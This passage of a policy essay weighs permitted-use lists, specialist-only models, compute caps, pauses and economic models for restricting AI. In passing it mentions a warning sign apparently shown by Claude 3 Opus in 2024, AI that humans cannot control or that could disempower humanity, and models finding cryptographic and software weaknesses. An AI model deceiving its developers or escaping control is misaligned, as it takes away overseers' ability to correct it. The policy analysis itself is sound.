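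The two positions are closer than they sound, because MIRI agrees that some subjects make a model dangerous much sooner than medicine would. It lists programming, AI research, human psychology and game theory among them. It also sketches how one might build an AI that specializes in medicine. A weak AI would read the medical literature and translate the bare facts into a special-purpose language, leaving out the people who wrote it and the world they live in. Developers would then train a new model on those facts alone and stop at the first warning sign of the kind that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus showed in 2024. MIRI thinks this might yield cures for cancer before any such sign appeared, but it still opposes the attempt because it trusts almost nobody to stop in time.

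The disagreement is mostly about how much biology a model can learn before it also learns to reason generally, and whether anyone would notice when it did. MIRI's design also sets a strict standard for what counts as a "specialist" model. A model trained on ordinary biology papers would not meet it, because those papers reveal a good deal about the people who wrote them.

AI models that score well on tests in one field tend to score well in others, but this is only weak evidence for MIRI's view of specialist models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation is 0.68 between two tests from different fields and 0.79 between two from the same field. (A correlation of 1 would mean that both tests put the models in the same order.) Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* similarly finds that a single dimension of general capability dominates the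 scores. However, developers train their models on everything at once, and a richer developer can buy more data in every field, so scores would rise together even if skill in one field did nothing for another.

Experiments that train a model in one area and test it in others are more informative. Most recent ones use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how a computer terminal would respond to commands, and its score rose from 32.8 to 47.0 within 100 training steps. The model also gained 11.5 points on software engineering, 11.8 on search and 5.0 on calls to outside tools, none of which this stage of training covered. The training did spill over into other areas, but all four tasks involve predicting what a computer will do next, and biology and AI research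 are much further apart than these tasks are.

Rules that confine AI to certain fields are harder to draft because similar subject matter is a poor guide to which skills transfer between tasks. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that practice at Sokoban, a simple puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, helped AI agents more in a simulated science environment than practice in a more realistic setting did.

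Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Gemma family, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Their explanation is that the training changes which strategies a model reaches for. In their idealised account, the chance that the trained model picks a strategy that works on a new problem is

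π₀(S ∩ M) / π₀(S)

Here π₀ is the probability the model gave to a set of strategies before training, S is the set that training favours for the new problem, and M is the set that would solve it. Suppose a model originally chose strategy A 20 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 50 percent, and that mathematics training favours A and B. The model's chance of choosing the right strategy then doubles from 20 to 40 percent on a biology problem that only A can solve, but falls from 50 percent to zero on one that only C can solve. On this account, training in biology would improve a model's AI research to the extent that the same habits, such as running controlled experiments, work in both fields, and could damage it otherwise.

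According to *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), reinforcement learning on mathematics alone produced only limited gains elsewhere, as Millidge would predict. But it also left the model's other skills largely intact. This weakens his argument, because a developer who gives a general-purpose model extra training in biology still has a general-purpose model.

Training a specialist model from scratch is more promising. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medical content out of the training text at the level of single words and word fragments. Their largest models were about as good at medicine as if they had been trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, while their other abilities suffered little. The filtering worked better as the models grew. A developer of medical models would have to do the reverse, keeping medicine and removing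 programming, AI research and psychology, which is much more to remove. MIRI would add that a sufficiently powerful model could work out the missing subjects, and one with internet access could look them up.

The nearest commercial test of Millidge's factor of 10 to 100 had modest results. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports that its model for biology and drug discovery beat the company's general-purpose GPT-5.4 on 6 of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a benchmark of research work. The model did better on an unpublished problem from a gene therapy company, where the best of its ten attempts at predicting how RNA sequences behave ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts. These results are only weak evidence against Millidge, because OpenAI doesn't claim to have spent a whole frontier budget on biology. OpenAI also calls GPT-Rosalind a "frontier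 reasoning model" and offers it through ChatGPT and its coding tool, so the model may not be narrow in Aguirre's sense.

A specialist-only rule that classified products by name or advertised purpose would therefore achieve very little. To work, the rule would have to govern the model's training data from the start. A model trained only on filtered biology data would probably stay narrow for a while, although none of these experiments tested such a model at frontier scale.

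### The lists that companies already keep

AI companies have already written their own permitted-use lists. In April 2026, Anthropic had a new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system.

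Anthropic decided not to put the model on general sale. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The programme gave them access only for defensive security work, although the model could presumably have done other tasks for them, such as drafting contracts or answering phones. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

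Unlike a statute, a private list like this binds only one company's customers, and the company can change it at will. Anthropic always intended to offer models of this class widely once its safeguards could block their most dangerous outputs. In October 2026 it moved the Glasswing members into a larger programme with three levels of access, which security professionals can apply to join.

OpenAI's conditions for GPT-Rosalind come even closer to a permitted-use list for science. Organisations apply through OpenAI's *Request access* form, which asks for "legitimate scientific research with clear public benefit". They must name a person accountable for safety and give access only to individuals with a defined, approved need. Whoever submits the form must show government identification. The model was at first available only to American companies, but since September 2026 eligible organisations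 anywhere can apply.

These lists show that a company can vet customers by purpose, at least when it has hundreds of them. But OpenAI vets biologists because misuse of biology could kill many people, and it doesn't ask a call centre to prove a clear public benefit before buying an ordinary model. A law confining AI to science and medicine would do the opposite, excluding the call centre while allowing the biologists access.

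### What counts as science

Biology is the most worrying example because much of it is dual-use, meaning the same work can serve health or harm. A model that predicts which mutations would let a virus escape our antibodies could help a laboratory design a longer-lasting vaccine, or help someone design a worse virus. More than 100 scientists had already called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data that developers use to train AI when OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI also vets organisations that want to use its ordinary models for some biological work, according to its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

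Millidge accepts that people could misuse a biology model to make "super viruses", but considers this a general danger of technology that existing laws and institutions can probably handle. He points out that Google's search engine also made dangerous knowledge easier to find. This comparison is inconsistent with the rest of his argument, because a search engine retrieves what somebody has already written, whereas he expects the specialist model to be so valuable because it would discover things that nobody knows. Aguirre is more cautious and would restrict which powerful systems companies may release for anyone to use and modify. A list of permitted uses that said only "biology" would allow work on both vaccines and "super viruses", so the list would have to approve particular laboratories or projects.

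A less frightening problem, but probably a far more common one, is deciding whether a drug company's marketing department may use advanced AI. If the list is of approved organisations, the whole company qualifies, and its marketers can use a frontier model to write advertisements while a furniture shop's marketers can't. If the list is of approved purposes, advertisements are excluded, but plenty of other work is hard to classify. Summarising trial results for doctors, recruiting patients for the next trial and writing the application to the regulator all help get a medicine to patients, but some of this work also helps sell it.

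OpenAI approves people as well as companies. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, only approved users get access, and the company's approval determines which workspaces and products they can use. This keeps the marketers out if their employer enforces it, but it does less to stop an approved chemist from writing a brochure for a colleague. Only checking the actual requests would catch that.

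A science exemption also would not protect the jobs of people who work in science. A drug company could replace its laboratory technicians and medical writers with AI and still be using it for a permitted purpose, since "research" refers to the work regardless of who does it. To protect those jobs, a legislature would need to add one of the employment rules described earlier.

AI work in mathematics can expose security weaknesses, although Millidge gives proving conjectures as an example of a safe use. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics. The companies told the American government, restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. They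 don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, do not share them. Even so, both companies have moved their switch to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

A permitted-use list for science would almost certainly have allowed this work, because it is mathematical research. If the list bound only customers, it also wouldn't cover a developer's tests of its own unreleased models. A specialist-only rule might not have prevented the work either, if mathematics were one of the approved fields.

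It isn't obvious that the law should have stopped the companies from looking for weaknesses in cryptographic systems. The companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that cryptographers come to trust a system by repeatedly trying to break it. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her argument is more plausible because two companies found such weaknesses separately, though both have a clear interest in its being accepted.

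A regulator would also have struggled to tell in advance which cryptographic research was dangerous. In July 2026 Anthropic had published two attacks that its researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview, one on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) could describe both in detail because neither affected any system in use. The work was much the same in July as in December, but the researchers happened to find different things.

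Both companies are now strengthening safeguards to stop their models, including those they use internally, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. In effect, they are prohibiting one use of AI within science. A legislature with a list of permitted uses could also prohibit this research, or it could allow it and require anyone who finds a new attack to tell the government before publishing it.

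## What a pause or slowdown would restrict

A pause or slowdown might have kept Anthropic and OpenAI from training the models that found those weaknesses. The main proposals differ in what they would forbid: training that uses more than a set amount of computation, research that makes AI more capable in general, models beyond an agreed level of capability, or development without a government's approval. Most of them would leave companies free to use the AI they already have for almost anything.

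### Caps on training

The most detailed plan is a draft treaty by researchers at MIRI, the non-profit that wants an international moratorium. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need no permission.

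The proposed treaty's upper limit on training computation is one hundredth of the threshold for a "frontier" model under California's SB 53. Two open-weight models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took roughly four and five times the limit, respectively. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and setting it too high could be disastrous.

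Companies could keep using models trained before the ban, however much computation the training took, and could keep replacing staff with them. Developers could also keep building systems for particular applications, such as self-driving cars. Many specialist models would probably be allowed, as long as their training stayed under the computation cap.

This leniency towards existing models assumes that they cannot substantially automate AI research, an assumption that is becoming less reliable. Scher and colleagues warn that once a developer has trained a model that can, governments will have to control how people use it as well as what developers train, which would require more invasive checks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability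 to build the next generation of AI. A treaty signed now might therefore also need to limit the use of AI for AI research.

### Why research would have to stop too

A cap on training doesn't hold for long by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continues, a run of C calculations carried out t years from now will be worth about

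C × 3ᵗ

of today's calculations. In two years, a run at the treaty's limit would match one of 9 × 10²⁴ today, and in a little over four years it would match one of 10²⁶. Over the same four years, a run just under 10²², which nobody would be monitoring, would come to match one at today's limit. Governments could compensate by cutting the cap by two-thirds every year. But after five years it would stand at about 4 × 10²¹, less than the amount the treaty originally left unmonitored.

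Better algorithms would also undermine limits on hardware. The treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, sixteen of them need about two years to do 10²⁴ calculations. After two more years in which algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same chips could get the same result in under three months. Scher and colleagues worry that home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

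The threefold rate is an average. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at that rate. A similar discovery during a pause could make the cap obsolete with little warning. The treaty would therefore also prohibit research aimed at more capable general models, much as governments already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

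Halting training seems to achieve little while research goes on. Anthropic recently postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January to improve its security and its alignment work, which tries to make AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a six-week delay of this kind pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The figure comes from a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Eli Lifland works. He thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

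Developers can also get around a training cap by spending more computation when the model is in use. A model that works on a problem for longer often does better without further training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warned that rapid growth in this kind of computation would derail regulation based on training-compute thresholds. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examines the problem for the MIRI treaty.

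### Controlling what developers do with their chips

The United States could slow its own developers without a treaty. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that companies use only internally. Lifland and colleagues think the government could order this today with little preparation. The government could enforce the pause by making companies use all their computing power to run models for outside customers, which would leave none for training or research.

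They regard this pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready. One such rule would let development resume if each company devoted at least, say, 70 percent of its computing power to outside customers and 25 percent to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. The company would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety research. Because rivals could read the results, a developer would have little to gain from disguising capability research as safety research, and auditors wouldn't need to decide whether an experiment was really about safety.

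The alternative rule would let companies automate AI research only with certain models, for instance those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This is a limit on use, though it applies to the developer rather than its customers.

Requiring AI developers to reserve a minimum share of their chips for customers could speed up the replacement of workers. A developer that had to reserve 70 percent would have a strong reason to find more customers, and cheaper AI would probably tempt more call centres to automate. IFP, a think tank, explicitly aims for wider use in its version of pacing. If the automation of AI research crossed a risk threshold, IFP would encourage companies to shift people and computing power to spreading existing AI more widely or making the research safer.

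In the long run, Lifland and colleagues would prefer a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause an existential catastrophe, and the government might require that estimate to stay below 1 percent a month. They give this number only as an example, but it is surprisingly high. It comes to about 11 percent over a year, and Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable. Lifland and colleagues also admit that such estimates are subjective, which makes the rule more vulnerable than the others to a malicious or incompetent government.

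### Capability limits and the power to block a model

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI systems, regardless of how much computation went into them. Under the official summary by Sanders and Casar, an AI system is superintelligent if it matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", if someone could easily modify it to do so, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Scher and colleagues reserve the term for AI that is substantially smarter than people at *all* cognitive tasks.

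The definition of superintelligence matters to people who use existing AI because the bill would ban deploying superintelligence as well as developing it, and a new federal agency would supervise its destruction. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI is already "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". Read literally, the bill could therefore prohibit a hospital from using a frontier model to draft discharge notes.

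Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would ban artificial superintelligence, which his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes as "machines humans cannot control". It would also temporarily pause the development of advanced AI, but customers would keep the models they have. People who violated the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. When the sponsors announced the bill in September, it was unclear how much support it would get, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

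Amodei would let developers keep advancing AI but give the government power to stop particular models. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes his outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would check models for biological, cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, and companies would have to wait before using a new model to help build a much stronger one.

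If a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could block its release, internal use or training. If the government did not block a model, customers could use it for any purpose, including replacing their staff.

In September, Amodei considered slowing the whole industry either by limiting the computing power that companies spend on capability research or by blocking models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards. He now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). Parekh calls the resulting system "something close to a license to train". OpenAI's leaders also called for shared limits on capability in an essay, but they named no government role or means of enforcement.

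Lifland would rather limit computing power. He supports giving the government the ability to block models, but doubts that officials could avoid contested judgments, because no one knows much about assessing these risks. Auditors can count chips much more easily than they can measure danger. But a chip limit treats careful and careless developers alike, and better algorithms would weaken it over time, as they would a cap on training. The chip limit still looks more workable for a government that wants to act next year.

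### Starting, ending and checking a pause

The proposals differ as much in their timing and supervision as in what they forbid:

| Proposal | What starts the restriction | What ends it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty by Scher and colleagues | Countries bring the agreement into force | Governments judge that AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous | Intelligence services, and inspectors in data centres |
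| Temporary pause by Lifland and colleagues | The US government orders it | Rules that allow training to resume are ready | Open, though auditors could check how companies use their chips |
| Bill by Sanders and Casar | The bill becomes law | For advanced AI, a working regulator with clear rules; for superintelligence, nothing | The new regulator |
| Outline by Amodei | A model reaches a capability threshold without matching safeguards | The safeguards catch up | A government agency, licensed testers and evaluators inside companies |

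Scher and colleagues are prepared for a halt lasting decades. Before lifting it, they would want alignment researchers to have a years-long record of solving problems and to agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse. World leaders might add other conditions, such as a plan for unemployment. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

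Amodei expects much more from a short delay. He argues that if developers had even an extra year or two before models became critically capable, and used it to work on alignment, they could greatly reduce the danger. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Scher and colleagues would answer that nobody can predict when a dangerous capability will appear, so waiting for more informative models risks waiting too long.

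The Sanders–Casar bill's condition for ending the pause is not directly tied to alignment. Congress could set up the regulator within a year, and the pause might then end with alignment unsolved. Congress could also underfund the regulator and prolong the pause indefinitely.

Verifying a treaty would depend on tracking hardware. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and their supply chain is concentrated enough that governments could track new chips from the factory. Governments would also have to find existing chips, using supply records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Inspectors would then need physical access to the data centres to check that the chips were running old models and not training new ones.

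Research is harder to police because people can work on new algorithms without a large building. Scher and colleagues are reassured that few people could contribute, perhaps thousands or tens of thousands. Governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. The small number will be less reassuring if AI does more of the research. Inspectors could also check that the medium-sized training runs the treaty permits use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

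### The case against a pause

A system that tracks chips and researchers would give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept this, but argue that the present course is more dangerous for democracy. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in existence. This argument should persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who think it is fifty years away would be accepting the surveillance for very little benefit.

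Other opponents would rather build defences, as Anthropic's partners do by using its models to find and fix software flaws. Scher and colleagues support this work but think it is insufficient. Attackers may get access to a capability before defenders have finished using it, and some weapons, possibly biological ones, may always be cheaper to use than to stop. Scher and colleagues also doubt that AI could make a long pause unnecessary by doing the alignment research itself. The first general systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones may be too dangerous to rely on.

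A long pause would also delay benefits that its opponents consider enormous. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Existing models and any specialist models the pause allowed could still do some of this work. Scher and colleagues do not dispute that their treaty would give up valuable capabilities, but they argue that the risk of extinction justifies the loss.

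Critics also distrust the companies now asking for restraint. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race while preparing to go public. A slowdown can benefit a company that is already ahead. Amodei has since written that nobody should treat self-regulation as a complete solution, because one company that refused to comply could put the public at risk.

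In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the legislation but considers even Anthropic's best safety practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

### Whether one country can act alone

The objection that most discourages governments from pausing is that their rivals would carry on. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer might reach the frontier in a couple of years. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down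 together.

Lifland and colleagues think that American action alone would slow China too. Chinese companies train some of their models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a technique called distillation, and might also steal American algorithms or models. If American models stopped improving, Chinese companies would have less to copy. The effect would be limited because Chinese developers could still learn from existing models and do their own research.

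Lifland would use a domestic pause mainly to gain time and show China that the United States was serious about a deal. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume development, but only as fast as it needed to keep its lead.

Six days after publishing his November essay, Amodei wrote on X that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He called the chances of China joining "very low" but added that "we should try". He also insisted that any pause be verifiable.

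Amodei had already said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said something similar in January. Amodei still doubts that a global pause would last, and prefers national rules, chip export controls and limits on distillation, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026).

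When discussing jobs, by contrast, Amodei said that risks to employment might require companies to deploy AI more slowly, according to the Chinese financial news service 格隆汇 in *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026). EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026) likewise describes a concern about how quickly AI spreads in the United States.

It makes sense to treat the two questions separately. A dangerous model built in China could harm people in Illinois no matter how careful American developers were. But Illinois can keep its therapists employed regardless of what China does, because its law covers anyone who offers therapy in the state.

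That advantage shrinks for work that companies trade across borders. If American call centres couldn't use AI, a bank in London could hire a foreign competitor that did. Congress could keep foreign call centres from serving American customers with AI, but it couldn't make customers abroad pay more for human agents. Manufacturers, software firms and other exporters would face the same problem. Some of the workers protected from replacement by AI would then lose their jobs to foreign competition.

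A broad limit on use could set the United States back more in its competition with China than a modest slowdown at the frontier would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that China is concentrating on practical applications, such as humanoid robots and drones, and mostly doesn't believe in superintelligence. The essay recommends that America protect its technical secrets and its lead in computing power, and compete as hard as it can in applications. If that is right, a permitted-use list that kept advanced AI out of American factories and offices would hold companies back in the area where China is trying to win.

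## The economic case for restricting AI sector by sector

Keeping AI out of factories and offices would leave a country's companies producing less than they could, even if the country had no foreign rivals. Economists have tried to work out when that loss is worth accepting. Their models mostly support slowing AI's spread by taxing its use, at higher rates where it could do more harm. The case for outright bans is limited to industries in which AI might do severe and lasting harm, and it weakens with each year in which no harm appears.

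### Waiting to find out whether AI is harmful

The model closest to a sector-limited rule is in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024). The model has many sectors, each of which can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that is improving faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Their examples include disinformation that damages democracy, mass unemployment and cyberattacks.

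Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one comes, the sectors that kept the old technology are safe. Some of those that switched to AI can go back, but the rest suffer the harm permanently. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that pupils were learning less. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so the best policy is to start with the sectors where AI could do least harm and add the others gradually.

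The rule for deciding which sectors should switch uses these symbols:

- *δ* (delta) is the yearly harm in a sector that is stuck after a disaster, relative to the quality of the new technology.
- *L* is the cut-off. Sectors with δ below L should switch now, and the others should wait.
- *α* (alpha) is how well the new technology suits a sector. The sector's output is α times the technology's quality.
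- *q* is the new technology's lead, measured so that e^(−q) is the old technology's quality as a fraction of the new one's.
- *μ* (mu) is the current estimate of the chance that a disaster is coming.
- *λ* (lambda) is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if it were coming.
- *η* (eta) is the chance that a sector that has switched can't go back.
- *ρ* (rho) is the rate at which society discounts the future.
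- *gN* and *gO* are the yearly growth rates of the new and old technologies.

The cut-off then satisfies

(L − α)/(ρ − gN) = (α − e^(−q))/(μλη) − e^(−q)/(ρ − gO)

L is the level of harm at which a sector's yearly gain from switching equals its expected loss. The yearly gain is α − e^(−q). The chance that a disaster strikes this year and leaves the sector stuck is μλη. A stuck sector loses everything the old technology would have produced from then on, worth e^(−q)/(ρ − gO) today. It also suffers harm in excess of what the new technology produces, worth (δ − α)/(ρ − gN) today.

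Suppose α is 1 in every sector and q is 0.5, so a sector that switches produces about 65 percent more. The chance that a disaster is coming is 20 percent (μ = 0.2). If it is coming, it arrives at a rate of 10 percent a year (λ = 0.1), and half of the sectors that have switched will be stuck (η = 0.5). Society discounts the future at 5 percent a year, while the new technology improves by 3 percent a year and the old one by 1 percent. Harm varies evenly across sectors, from 1 to 3 times what the sector would produce with AI. Then

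(L − 1)/0.02 = 0.393/0.01 − 0.607/0.04 ≈ 24.2

so L is about 1.48, and 24 percent of sectors should adopt AI now. The other 76 percent should wait, even though there is an 80 percent chance that no disaster will ever come.

If μ, the estimated risk of disaster, were 10 percent instead of 20, 64 percent of sectors should adopt AI. The estimate would fall that far after about eight years without a disaster. AI's lead would also grow during those years, so by then about 84 percent of sectors should adopt it.

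Surprisingly, faster improvement in AI is a reason to adopt it in fewer sectors. If AI improved by 4 percent a year instead of 3, with everything else as in the first case, only 12 percent of sectors should adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that harm grows with the technology's abilities, because a model that writes better also writes better disinformation. At a discount rate of 5 percent, harm that grows by 3 percent a year has a present value of 50 times the first year's harm, and harm that grows by 4 percent has a present value of 100 times that amount. The gain from switching this year is the same in both cases. Waiting also gives up a smaller share of the technology's value when growth is fast, because most of that value then lies far in the future.

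Faster growth also has a weaker opposite effect, because it widens AI's lead over the old technology. This effect can justify more adoption in the early years, but after some point the growing harm always outweighs it.

Using figures closer to the American economy, Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 percent. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. To get the 20 percent starting risk, for example, they took the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, about 10 percent, and doubled it to allow for lesser disasters. The model also breaks down if AI grows faster than the discount rate, because the future becomes infinitely valuable.

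The growth result depends heavily on the kind of harm AI does. In their online appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman show that faster growth is a reason to adopt AI sooner if the harm stays the same size as the technology improves, or in sectors where the harm is smaller than what AI produces. Lost wages would usually be smaller, because a call centre that covers its costs can't have paid its agents more than the value of their work, and it produces more with AI than it did before. So unless unemployment does a lot of damage beyond the lost pay, the argument that rapid progress calls for slower adoption applies much better to disinformation or weapons than to call centres.

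### Why taxes come before bans

Without restrictions, companies would adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the harm. Disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still make money for a social media company. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by assuming that each company bears only the square root of the harm, or about 1.4 when the harm is 2. In the first example above, 60 percent of sectors would then switch to AI immediately, although only 24 percent should.

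Three sectors from that example show the problem. The amounts are percentages of what the sector would produce in a year with AI.

| Harm (δ) | Gain from switching | Expected loss to society | Expected loss to the company | Should it switch? | Does it switch if untaxed? | Tax that corrects this |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 39 | 25 | 20 | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| 2 | 39 | 65 | 36 | No | Yes | 29 |
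| 3 | 39 | 115 | 52 | No | No | 63 |

The tax equals the expected harm that the company ignores. Companies would pay it every year they used AI, until a disaster struck. In the example, the tax would at first fall by about 5 percent a year as the risk came to look smaller. If AI improved faster than people learned about its dangers, the tax would rise.

Setting these rates requires detailed knowledge of each sector. A government without that knowledge could tax AI at the same rate everywhere, but this would delay adoption in all sectors without changing the order in which they adopt it. If social media companies bear the smallest share of the harm they cause, they will still adopt AI first.

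A ban can change the order in which sectors adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman would let sectors below some level of harm choose freely whether to use AI, and bar the rest from using it until a set date. They call this a "regulatory sandbox", but it works like a prohibited-use list with an expiry date. They prove that if every company bears less than the full harm it causes by using AI, some ban of this kind is better than no regulation. A badly chosen ban could still make things worse. Combining a ban with a uniform tax generally works better than either alone.

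The model supports the existing bans only in part. Illinois's ban on AI therapists, for example, has no expiry date. A permitted-use list for science and medicine fits the model even less well. In the model, early adoption is best where AI can do little harm or is unusually productive, and in biology AI is probably both very productive and capable of great harm.

### Learning from use, and harm that spreads

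Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether one sector uses AI or all of them do. They think this is reasonable because people can recognise many misuses before a technology spreads widely. The economist Joshua Gans questions this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He assumes instead that people discover harm only through real use, and that wider use makes them more likely to discover it.

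His model has two periods. AI brings a benefit of b per period and, with probability μ, does harm of d, which is larger than b. If companies can drop AI once it proves harmful, trying it everywhere in the first period is worth

b − μd + β(1 − μ)b

where β is the weight society gives to the second period. Suppose b is 1, d is 3 and β is 0.9. Without any chance to learn, society should adopt AI only if the probability of harm is below 33 percent. When use reveals the harm, a trial is worthwhile up to about 49 percent. So a government that expects AI to do more harm than good may still want companies to try it.

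If companies can't drop AI later, the prospect of learning more about its risks makes optimists more cautious and pessimists more willing to allow some use. With the same numbers, a government that puts the probability of harm at 25 percent would at first want AI in about 78 percent of the economy, compared with all of it if no learning were possible. At 35 percent, it would want AI in about 46 percent of the economy, compared with none.

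Which assumption is better depends on the harm. Anthropic learned from its own tests what Claude Mythos Preview could do to software before offering the model to customers, but no laboratory test can show how many call-centre agents will lose their jobs or how soon they will find others. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in *Economic Policy*, lists the replacement of workers among the harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

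This weakens the case for a nationwide ban to protect jobs more than it weakens the case for a ban in a single state. Illinois can watch what happens to therapists and their clients in states that allow AI therapy, which it couldn't do if every state passed the same ban. In the first version of their paper, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) themselves suggest that adopting AI in a few sectors as an experiment might make sense.

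Based on the evidence of the past year, I think a bigger problem is that AI keeps changing while people learn about it.

 

Acemoglu and Lensman treat advanced AI as one technology whose dangers are fixed but unknown, so each year without a disaster lowers the estimated risk. But developers replace their models every few months. Ten years of safe chatbot use would be little evidence that the first system able to run a company by itself is safe, and each new frontier model could push the estimated risk back up. A pause would make their assumption more realistic, because people would be learning about the same models from one year to the next.

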